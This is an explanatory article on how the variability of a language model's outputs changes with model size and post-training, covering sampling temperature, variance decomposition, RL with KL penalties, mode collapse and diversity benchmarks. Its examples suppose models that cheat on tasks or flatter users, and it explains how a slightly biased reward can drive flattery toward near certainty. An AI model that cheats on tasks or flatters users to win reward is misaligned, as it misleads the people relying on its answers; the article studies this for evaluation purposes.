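# How the spread of a language model's behavior changes with model size and post-training

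## What does it mean for a model's behavior to vary on one prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Software then draws a continuation at random from those probabilities, so two answers from the same model to the same question can differ in wording, in substance, or in whether the model agrees to answer. For example, a chatbot may refuse a request in nineteen conversations and comply in the twentieth. The developers and outside evaluators who test a model before release see only a sample of its answers, and much of their experience comes from smaller models. They want to know how the spread of a model's behavior changes with size and further training, and in particular whether a behavior that appears once in a thousand answers from a small model will disappear or become usual in a large one.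 The answer depends on which kind of spread they mean, because researchers use the word "variance" for several different quantities.

### Sampling and temperature

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 draws, each depending on the ones before it. An early draw can determine much of what follows. For example, a refusal becomes much more likely once an answer has opened with an apology.

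Whoever runs the model can sharpen or flatten the probabilities with a setting called temperature. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the usual formula, in which y_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature:

probability of token i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

At T = 1, the formula returns the network's own probabilities. Lowering T below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the top token. Two related settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total. Evaluators cannot always choose these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave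 temperature, top-k and top-p out of their requests, and some values produce an error.

Training determines the logits. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, using a very large collection of it. Sampled at temperature 1, the base model continues a prompt in roughly the variety of ways that the writers of that text would have. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it further on example outputs, on people's preferences between pairs of answers, or by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score. Post-training changes the probabilities of the model's outputs but not the procedure for sampling them.

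### The rate of a behavior and its variance

A behavior is any yes-or-no property of an output, such as refusing, flattering the user or cheating on a task. Its per-prompt rate, p, is the probability that one sampled output shows the behavior when the prompt and sampling settings are held fixed. Some papers call this the elicitation probability. The overall rate is the average of the per-prompt rates over a set of prompts.

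Each output scores 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. The average score is p, and because 0 and 1 are their own squares, the average squared score is also p. The within-prompt variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average score, which is p - p², or p(1 - p). The table gives this variance for several rates, next to two other measures that recur in the literature.

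| Per-prompt rate p | Within-prompt variance p(1 - p) | Entropy (bits) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | -9.2 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.08 | -4.6 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.29 | -2.9 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.08 | 4.6 |

Variance is near zero when a behavior's rate is close to either 0% or 100%, so a fall in variance does not show whether the behavior became more or less common. A drop from 0.0475 to 0.0099 could mean that the rate fell from 5% to 1% or that it rose from 5% to 99%. Variance can also rise and then fall while the rate only rises. If a behavior climbs from 1% in a small model to 99% in a large one, its variance peaks at 0.25 when the rate is 50%, but a comparison of only the smallest and largest models would show no change in variance. Whether it is good that larger models are "more consistent" therefore depends on what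 they do consistently.

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. To compute it, one multiplies each outcome's probability by the logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign. For a yes-or-no behavior, entropy rises and falls with the variance. Entropy also works for larger sets of outcomes, such as all the tokens that could come next or all the texts a model could write, but its value then depends heavily on what counts as an outcome. A model that always refuses but words each refusal differently has high entropy over texts and zero entropy over whether it refuses. Atil and colleagues found a similar difference when they put the same questions to GPT-4o ten times. On one multiple-choice task, the model chose the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but its full text did not match across all ten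 runs for any question.

Unlike variance and entropy, log-odds, ln(p / (1 - p)), distinguish rates near zero from rates near one. They also spread out the rates near zero, where variance barely changes. A fall from 1% to 0.01% lowers the log-odds by about as much as a fall from 50% to 1%. A straight line fitted to log-odds never predicts a rate below zero or above one, which makes the scale convenient for extrapolation. However, a behavior that an evaluator never observed has an estimated rate of zero, and zero has no finite log-odds.

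The log-odds scale is also close to what the network computes. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) work through a vocabulary of two tokens, where each token's probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is the log-odds. Temperature divides this difference, so at T = 0.5 the log-odds double. A token with a probability of 60% goes to 69%, and one at 5% goes to about 0.3%.

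### Within prompts and between prompts

Per-prompt rates differ from one prompt to the next, and this adds a second source of spread, the between-prompt variance. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, connects the two:

total variance = average of p(1 - p) over prompts + variance of p across prompts

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) both base their analysis of benchmark scores on this identity. For yes-or-no behaviors, the total variance always equals P(1 - P), where P is the overall rate. Two models with the same overall rate therefore have the same total variance and can differ only in how it is divided between the identity's terms.

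Suppose two models both cheat on 5% of attempts over a large set of prompts. The even model cheats with a probability of 5% on every prompt, while the all-or-nothing model always cheats on 5% of the prompts and never on the others. The total variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for both. For the even model, all of this variance is within prompts, because each prompt has a variance of 0.0475 and the cheating rate is the same on every prompt. For the all-or-nothing model, the variance within each prompt is zero, so all of the variance is between prompts, where it equals 0.05 × (1 - 0.05)² + 0.95 × (0 - 0.05)² = 0.0475.

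Sampling one output per task would never tell these models apart. Sampling ten outputs on a single task would start to, because the even model has a 40% chance of cheating at least once, while the all-or-nothing model still has a 5% chance. Users of the even model can't fully trust any single run, whereas users of the all-or-nothing model can trust it on most tasks but will see it cheat every time on a few. Polarization is a shift from the even pattern toward the all-or-nothing one, in which intermediate rates move toward zero on some prompts and one on others. This can happen without any change in the overall rate.

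Real models fall between these extremes. Wang compared many models on benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong and found that the beta distribution with parameters P and 1 - P fits the per-question accuracies well. This distribution is concentrated near 0 and 1, and its variance is P(1 - P)/2, so a model that followed it exactly would have half its total variance within prompts and half between them. Wang's data only cover correctness, so we don't know whether refusals or cheating follow the same distribution.

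Changing the temperature can shift variance between the within-prompt and between-prompt components without changing the network. Miller imagines a test of true-or-false questions on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the average within-prompt variance is 1/6 and the between-prompt variance is 1/12. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0, so the within-prompt variance falls to zero and the between-prompt variance triples to 1/4. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 also raises the overall rate of correct answers from 67% to 75%. Wang found a similar shift when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Most of the variation was within questions at temperature 0.8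 and between questions at 0.2, with a similar total at both.

Two models may therefore differ in polarization only because they were sampled at different temperatures. Low temperature also hides rare behaviors. If a single token decides whether a model cheats, and the cheating token has a probability of 5% on every prompt, the model never cheats under greedy decoding. The effect of temperature on behavior is harder to predict for longer outputs, because temperature acts on individual tokens and a behavior is a property of the whole text. Suppose a model can open a refusal in four ways, each with a probability of 15%, and can open a compliant answer in only one way, with a probability of 40%. It refuses 60% of the time at temperature 1 and always complies at temperature 0.

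### Other things called variance

Within-prompt variance is how much one model's outputs differ across many samples from the same prompt with the same settings. People often use the same name for three other quantities.

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning also changes what a model does. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, define a mean and a variance of performance over all the meaning-preserving variants of a prompt. Each variant is a new prompt with its own per-prompt rate, so this spread is the part of the between-prompt variance that remains when the request stays the same. It can exceed the spread among repeated samples from one wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models questions in seven equivalent wordings and drew five answers to each wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations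 of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. Two samples at rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 - p), so the 6.6% corresponds to an average within-prompt variance of 0.033.

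Many studies cannot make that separation because they draw only one output per wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) split the variance in correctness into the difficulty of the question and the effect of typos, padding, paraphrase and similar changes. These changes account for up to half of the variance for a given model. They treat this figure as an upper bound because a single run mixes sampling noise into it. The proportions also depend on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) attribute 10.56% of the variance in the originality of answers to repeated sampling from one model and 36.43% to the prompt. For the number of ideas produced, repeated sampling accounts for 33.70% and the prompt for 4.22%.

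Training the same model twice gives two different models, because software fills the network with random numbers before training and shuffles the training data. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), varying only these two things, to measure how much scores vary by chance. The seed, a number that sets these random choices, affects the answers to all prompts together, so testing on more prompts does not average its effect away. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed and found more significant differences than chance would produce on the benchmark Natural Questions, and fewer on HellaSwag, a test of plausible continuations. Most comparisons by size use one trained model per size, so they can't show how much another seed would have changed the results.

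The last quantity describes the measurement, not the model. An estimate of p from K independent samples has a variance of p(1 - p)/K, which shrinks as K grows. If the true rate is 5%, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 samples and 0.22 with 10,000, while the within-prompt variance is 0.0475 in both cases. A narrower error bar in a study of a larger model may therefore mean only that the study used more samples. How many samples to take per prompt depends on the split between within-prompt and between-prompt variance. Some errors do not shrink with more samples. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, includes the choice of temperature and scoring method among them, because every sample in a study shares the same choice.

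### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same prompt, although in theory it should always give the same one. Atil and colleagues set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed and ran five models ten times each on eight tasks. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points between identical runs. In one setting, Llama-3-8B, run through a hosted service, chose the same option all ten times for only 22% of the college mathematics questions. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware, without the optimizations that services use for speed, the results were deterministic.

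Rounding explains much of this numerical nondeterminism. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the other requests the chip is handling. Fu and colleagues measured the effect on token probabilities over 50 repeated runs. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, but the probabilities changed noticeably only when they were between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. This happens because of the slope of the softmax function, which for two tokens is again p(1 - p). A shift of 0.1 in the logit difference moves a probability of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 1% by only about 0.1 percentage points.

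Rounding noise shifted token probabilities by similar amounts in four Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, so it gives no reason by itself to expect larger models to be steadier. These shifts were measured at a softmax temperature of 1, and finished texts were not compared. If larger models more often put a token's probability near zero or one, the same noise would change fewer of their tokens. Numerical noise usually causes less variation than the other sources. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, repeated greedy answers to one wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while changing the wording affected correctness in up to 16.4%.

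### Why comparisons by size mislead

Model size means the number of parameters. To isolate its effect, an experimenter would train models of the same design at several sizes, using the same data and recipe, repeat each run with different seeds, and post-train all the resulting models identically. Developers seldom train families of released models this way. They may train the larger models on more data, and they adjust the recipe to the size. They may also put more effort into post-training the model they expect most people to use. A trend across such a family reflects all of these differences as well as size.

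Distillation makes the effect of size even harder to isolate. A developer distils a model by training it to imitate the outputs or token probabilities of another, usually larger, model. The distilled model's spread then comes partly from the model it imitates, so comparing the two can understate the effect of size alone.

Training recipe can matter a great deal even when size is constant. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B are successive releases from Meta with the same nominal number of parameters. Faghih and colleagues found that their average success rates on reworded questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Yet Llama-3 was 10.0 points more likely to get all of five wordings right and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right, which puts it closer to the all-or-nothing pattern. If the models had also differed in size, a reader might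 well have attributed the whole difference to size.

A setting can change how much a model's answers vary even when the network stays the same. When Faghih and colleagues turned on extended reasoning before answering in Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.0 points, but the share of questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. According to Anthropic's guide, adaptive reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, so an evaluator who compares it with a small open model that answers directly is comparing different ways of producing an answer as well as different networks.

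## What does theory predict about spread as models grow and are post-trained?

Pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of human text, including the probabilities of rare behaviors. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model toward probabilities that depend on the score, and even a small difference in score can move the probability of a rare behavior most of the way to zero or one.

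### Pretraining and the rate in the data

During pretraining, developers adjust the network to lower its cross-entropy loss. This is the average of -ln q(y) over human texts y, where q(y) is the probability that the model gives to the text. The loss splits into two parts:

cross-entropy loss = H(d) + KL(d ‖ q)

Here d is the distribution of human text and H(d) is its entropy. KL(d ‖ q) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(d(y) / q(y)) over human texts y. It is zero when d and q are identical and positive otherwise. The entropy of human text doesn't depend on the model, so a larger model can lower its loss only by lowering the divergence.

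The divergence in turn limits how far the rate of any one behavior can be from its rate in the data. Suppose that a fraction a of human continuations of a prompt show the behavior, and that the model shows it at rate b. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) splits the divergence accordingly:

KL(d ‖ q) = a ln(a / b) + (1 - a) ln((1 - a) / (1 - b)) + a × (KL among texts with the behavior) + (1 - a) × (KL among the other texts)

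The sum of the first two terms measures the mismatch in rates and is zero only when b equals a, so b must approach a as the divergence approaches zero. If 3% of human continuations show the behavior, the model's rate should approach 3%, not 0% or 100%. A model that never showed the behavior would have an infinite loss.

However, small errors in the rate add very little to the loss. If the model's rate is 1% where the human rate is 3%, the loss rises by 0.013 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). By comparison, the total loss on a 500-token text is 1,000 nats if the average is 2 nats per token. A model can therefore predict text almost as well as possible and still be wrong by a factor of three about how often a rare behavior occurs.

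*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard inequality to limit the error. For a yes-or-no behavior, the gap between a and b is at most the square root of 2 × KL(d ‖ q), where KL is the divergence over the whole text. If the divergence is 0.0001 nats per token, it totals 0.05 nats over a 500-token text, and the inequality still allows a gap of 32 percentage points. The theory therefore predicts what rate a model should eventually reach, but not how large the model must be to reach it or whether the rate will approach it from above or below.

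There is some evidence that base models match the spread of human text one token at a time. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) estimates which temperature best fits human text under a range of small and medium-sized models. The estimates are all close to 1, from about 0.9 for code to 1.1 for jokes. They are based on the models' predictions of text that people wrote, but a model's own long outputs can behave differently.

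Post-training on example outputs usually lowers the same loss as pretraining but on different text, so it moves the model's rate of a behavior toward the rate in the examples. If one in a thousand of a developer's example answers flatters the user, the model's rate of flattery should move toward 0.1%, whatever the rate was in the pretraining data.

### Sharper predictions from context

How often people behave a certain way depends on the context, and a larger model may infer more from that context. Suppose 3% of replies in a collection of online discussions are insulting, and all the insulting ones are in the 4% of threads that are already hostile, where they make up 75% of replies. A small model that can't recognize hostile threads does best by giving insults a probability of 3% everywhere. A model that can recognize them does better by giving insults a probability of 75% in hostile threads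 and zero in the others.

Both models have an overall rate of 3% and a total variance of 0.0291. The small model's variance is all within prompts, while the larger model's is 0.0075 within prompts and 0.0216 between them. Better prediction can thus move the rates on individual prompts toward 0% or 100% without changing the overall rate. But if nothing in a hostile thread indicates which replies will be insulting, the rate on those threads should stay at 75% however large the model gets.

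Longer contexts sharpen predictions in real text. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the next-token entropy of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on passages of increasing length. In general web text, the average entropy was still falling at about 10,000 characters, partly because the models could predict a growing share of tokens almost with certainty. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model themselves, its predictions from short contexts soon stopped improving much, while those from long contexts improved more slowly.

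This supports the idea that models learn to use more of the context as training continues. It is weaker evidence about model size, because three of the four models had almost the same loss on contexts beyond 1,000 characters.

### Entropy calibration

During pretraining, a language model predicts each token from the real text before it, but when generating, it continues from its own earlier tokens. A slightly odd choice can then put the model in a context unlike any in its training data. Researchers call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of its generations equals its loss on human text. A perfect model would be calibrated, because both quantities would equal the entropy of the data.

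Braverman and colleagues found that, for language models of the time, the entropy of long generations was higher than the loss on human text. They reported both as perplexity, the exponential of the loss or entropy, which is the effective number of choices for the next word. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 for its own long generations. Perplexity also rose for the three other models they tested, with the smallest rise from 28.1 to 34.7. They also proved that a very small error per token can, in the worst case, become a large error in the entropy of a long text.

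Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, asked whether scale corrects this drift. They began with a simplified model of text in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1 / i^α. The exponent α describes how quickly the probabilities of rarer tokens fall. After training on m tokens, the simplified model samples from the tokens it has encountered. If it ever generates a token that occurred only once in training, it derails and produces high-entropy text from then on. The probability of generating such a token is proportional to

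m^(1/α - 1)

When α is 1.5, the exponent is -1/3, so ten times as much data cuts the probability of derailing by a little more than half. When α is close to 1, as is typical of human language, the exponent is close to zero and more data barely reduces that probability, because larger datasets keep adding new rare tokens. Cao and colleagues suggest the same is true of rare ideas.

They then tested base models from four families, with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each time, the model continued a human-written opening for up to 1,024 tokens. They measured the calibration error, which is the entropy of the continuations minus the loss on human text, and fitted it as a power of model size. The table gives the exponents.

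| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about -0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | -0.10 | about 0 | about -0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | -0.33 | about -0.2 | about -0.35 |

On average, the exponent was about -0.05 for the two prose datasets and -0.3 for code. A model ten times larger would therefore have about 11% less calibration error on prose and about half as much on code. The prediction was fairly close, but it is based on three datasets and assumes that training data grows in proportion to model size. The developers of three of the four model families have not published their training data, so differences in data may explain some of the trend.

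Base models of every size generated text that was more spread out than human text, which counts against the idea that scale alone makes their long outputs narrow. The results do not show how the rate of any particular behavior changes with size.

Cao and colleagues also found that lowering the temperature or training a model to follow instructions reduces the entropy but raises the loss on human text, so the model covers less of what people write. They prove that adjusting each token's probability by the expected entropy of what follows could, in theory, calibrate a model without raising its loss, but this procedure takes too much computation to use.

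### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In reinforcement learning, a reward r(y) scores each output y. The score may come from an automatic check or from a second model trained on people's preferences. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose distribution is p0. They then look for the distribution q that maximizes

J(q) = average of r(y) under q - β KL(q ‖ p0)

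where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, define

q\*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(q\*(y) / p0(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective cancels p0 and leaves

J(q) = β ln Z - β KL(q ‖ q\*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when q equals q\*. The optimum is therefore q\*, the starting distribution with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r(y) / β) and rescaled. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with p0 as the prior, the reward as the evidence and q\* as the posterior.

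Now suppose that every output with some behavior earns Δr more than every output without it, and that rewards are otherwise equal. All outputs with the behavior gain the same factor, exp(Δr / β), relative to the others. The odds p / (1 - p) grow by that factor, so

new log-odds = old log-odds + Δr / β

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same formula for rewards of zero and one. The table applies it to a behavior that starts with a probability of 1% (log-odds of -4.6).

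| Shift Δr / β | New rate | Within-prompt variance |
|---|---|---|
| -5 | 0.007% | 0.00007 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.0099 |
| +1 | 2.7% | 0.026 |
| +5 | 60% | 0.24 |
| +10 | 99.55% | 0.0045 |

A small difference in reward can produce shifts of this size. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.005 shifts the log-odds by +5, and an advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10^43. If a scoring model even slightly favors flattery, the optimum for that score may be a model that almost always flatters.

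The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the sign of Δr on a prompt determines whether the behavior's rate there moves toward one or toward zero. If the behavior gets more reward on every prompt, its rate rises on every prompt. If refusing gets more reward on dangerous requests and less on harmless ones, the refusal rate moves toward one on dangerous requests and toward zero on harmless ones. The overall rate then depends on the mix of prompts.

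Model size does not appear in the formula. A larger model may start with different log-odds, and its developers may use a different reward or a weaker penalty. It may also get closer to the optimum in the same number of training steps. Any of these could make larger post-trained models more extreme, but the formula does not imply that they will be.

### Uneven rewards, no penalty and no advantage

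Outputs that share a behavior seldom all earn the same reward. When rewards vary within each group, the shift in log-odds becomes

ln(average of exp(r / β) over outputs with the behavior) - ln(average of exp(r / β) over the others)

with both averages taken under the starting model. The exponential gives the best outputs in each group extra weight. For example, suppose that outputs without the behavior all earn 0.5. Of the outputs with it, 90% earn 0 and 10% earn 1, so their average is only 0.1. With β = 1, the behavior falls from 1% to 0.7%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 13%, because its rare successes now outweigh its frequent failures. An evaluator who knew only the average rewards would predict the wrong direction. Cheating on a difficult task could have this pattern if most attempts fail but the successful ones earn full marks.

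Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, if a single output has the highest reward, the optimal model produces that output every time. Each behavior then has a rate of either one or zero, depending on whether that output shows it. They attribute this result to the objective, since it would occur even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration.

When Δr is zero and rewards do not vary within the groups, the optimum leaves the rate unchanged. A behavior that is not rewarded directly can still become more common if it tends to occur in outputs that score well. Suppose the reward is one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model restricted to its correct outputs. If 1% of all answers but 5% of correct ones contain an apology, the apology rate at the optimum rises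 toward 5% and no higher, because the filtered model keeps the proportions among correct answers.

### Mode collapse

In practice, training often concentrates a model's outputs on a few of the available good answers, which is called mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents this, because the formula for q\* gives every output a probability above zero whenever the starting model does. This is correct, but when β is small, that probability can be above zero and still negligible, such as 10^-43. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving diversity, while GX-Chen and colleagues show that with common settings the optimum is often concentrated on one kind of answer. Both use the same formula, so which conclusion holds depends mostly on how strong the penalty is and how much rewards differ.

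Loss of spread is harder to explain when answers earn equal rewards, because the optimum should then preserve their starting proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2 and gave both answers the same reward. With the usual penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single answer, in most cases 1, which was more likely at the start. The optimum never changes which of two equally rewarded answers is more likely, so it cannot account for the runs that ended up producing 2.

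The training process offers one explanation. The model learns from its own samples, so a correct answer that is already common receives more reinforcement. In an idealized model with a separate logit for each kind of answer and no penalty, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, give update rules from which it follows that the log-ratio of two correct answers with probabilities π1 and π2 changes at a rate proportional to

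(1 - P)(π1 - π2)

where P is the total probability of a correct answer. Whichever answer is ahead pulls further ahead, and with unlimited training it takes all the probability. The reward is indifferent between them. In a real run, which learns from a limited number of samples, chance could also put the less likely answer ahead early on.

The same mechanism slows changes in rare behaviors. If a behavior occurs in 0.1% of outputs and the developer draws 16 outputs per prompt, only 1.6% of these groups of 16 contain it. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected size of the training signal for an answer with probability p is at most proportional to p(1 - p), which is also the within-prompt variance. This value is 25 times smaller at 1% than at 50%. A rewarded behavior may therefore stay rare for much of training and then rise quickly, while a penalized one may persist at a low rate because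 training seldom samples it.

To test this account, d'Aliberti and colleagues saved one correct example of each kind of solution found in training and kept training the model on all of them equally. At the end, the probability that two correct answers used different solutions was 0.376, against 0.004 without the saved examples. Saving only the first solution for each prompt, with no alternatives, still raised it to 0.218, so failing to retain rare solutions is only part of the explanation.

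Dymetman gives another explanation, based on what the network can represent. A given network can easily concentrate on one correct answer but may be unable to keep all correct answers in their original proportions. In a toy example, there are 27 possible three-token sequences, and the nine that begin and end with the same token are correct. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't in general make the last token match the first. At β = 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on one sequence, although the same kind of model could have come much closer to the filtered model. By this account, a larger and more flexible network might collapse less, but such a small example can't show how much less.

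Researchers also disagree about whether the form of the divergence causes the loss of diversity. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* attribute the loss to KL(q ‖ q\*), which averages over the model's own outputs and so adds little penalty for good answers that the model rarely produces. Averaging over the target's outputs instead would penalize those omissions heavily. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible model can match the target under either form, so the choice of target matters more. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability.

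### Predictions that measurements can test

Pretraining should move a model's rate of a behavior toward the rate in its training data. On prompts where the human rate is known, the rate in base models should level off near it as size increases. A line fitted to the log-odds of small models would overshoot if extended past that point. Where prompts contain clues that only larger models can use, between-prompt variance should grow with size while the overall rate stays near the human one.

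Reward should move a behavior's rate toward zero or one by an amount researchers can check. At the optimum, prompts with the same reward advantage should have the same shift in log-odds, whatever their starting rates. A shift of +5 raises a rate of 1% to 60%, but a rate of 0.01% to only 1.5%. Halving β should double the shift. For behaviors with no reward advantage, researchers can repeat the training with different seeds. If the rate barely changes from its starting value, the run is close to the optimum. If some runs end near zero and others near one, the training process is pushing the rate to an extreme.

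## Do larger models write more similar texts?

Several comparisons within model families suggest that larger post-trained models repeat themselves more when someone makes the same request again, such as for a joke or a gift idea. Other studies report that larger models are more diverse. The findings differ largely because some studies count every different output, while others count only the different outputs that are good.

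### Four measures of diversity

Lexical diversity is variety of wording. Researchers usually measure it by how rarely short sequences of words recur. This measure doesn't take meaning into account, so ten rewordings of the same joke can score high.

Semantic diversity is how much a set of texts varies in meaning. Researchers can measure it with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then average the distance between the lists for each pair of outputs. They can also have a language model rate how similar two outputs are.

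Counting unique answers means grouping equivalent outputs and counting the groups, which requires a rule for when two outputs are equivalent.

The fourth measure counts differences only among outputs that pass a quality check. Shypula, Li and colleagues call this effective semantic diversity in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025). They point out that random tokens would be as diverse as possible but useless.

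These measures can give opposite results for the same outputs. Suppose you ask a small model and a large one ten times each to name an African capital.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Nairobi (2), Cairo (2), Kinshasa | Nairobi (4), Cairo (3), Kinshasa, Accra, Dakar |
| Wrong answers | Lagos, Casablanca, Johannesburg, Mombasa, Alexandria | none |
| Different answers | 8 | 5 |
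| Different correct answers | 3 | 5 |
| Pairs of answers that differ | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| Pairs that differ and are both correct | 8 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| Share of correct pairs that differ | 8 of 10 | 36 of 45 |

The large model gives fewer distinct answers than the small one, but more distinct correct answers. Among pairs of correct answers, 80% differ for both models, so their correct answers are equally diverse.

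Results also depend on how many outputs researchers draw. If a model has a limited number of possible answers, the number of different answers divided by the number of samples falls toward zero as sampling continues. Shypula and colleagues show that the share of pairs that differ settles instead at a fixed value. If π_i is the probability of answer i, that value is

1 - Σ_i π_i²

Counts from studies that drew 10, 32 and 50 outputs per prompt are therefore not directly comparable.

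### Unique answers in ten samples

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 post-trained models 1,100 prompts that invite many different answers. They wrote 100 of the prompts and took the rest from real ChatGPT conversations. Each model answered each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Two answers counted as different if a user who had seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names did not count as different. To apply this rule, the researchers trained a small language model on 1,000 pairs of answers they had labeled. It agreed with human labels 79% of the time.

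They also calculated a utility score, which combines diversity with quality. They assumed that after each answer, a user has an 80% chance of asking for another. A new answer scores from 1 to 10 for quality, and a repeated answer scores zero. The table gives the results for the two families whose sizes are public.

| Model | Utility | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
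| Gemma 2, 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |

In both families, the largest model gave about half as many distinct answers as the smallest, but the number did not fall steadily with size. Among the Llama models, the 405B model gave more distinct answers than the 70B model. The Llama models come from three releases, so differences in post-training may explain some of the pattern. Within the 3.1 release, the number fell from 5.24 at 8B to 3.20 at 405B.

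Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers in its family but had the lowest utility, because many of its answers were poor. Utility among the Llama models peaked at 8B. In the Gemma family, the smallest model gave the most distinct answers and had the highest utility. Larger models did better when Zhang and colleagues scored only one answer, but this advantage disappeared as later answers counted for more.

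A model that gives the same answer every time may still be able to produce others. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers that Zhang and colleagues print, while eight people named eight different cars. But when the researchers kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, GPT-4o and two other large models roughly matched the human group's diversity.

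### Diversity among good outputs

Shypula and colleagues compared Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to versions with 70 billion. They tested base models and several post-trained versions. They drew 32 outputs for each of 100 story prompts and 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results.

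Stories have no such test, so a language model rated each story's quality and the similarity of pairs of stories, both from 0 to 1. The score for a pair was

quality of story A × quality of story B × (1 - similarity)

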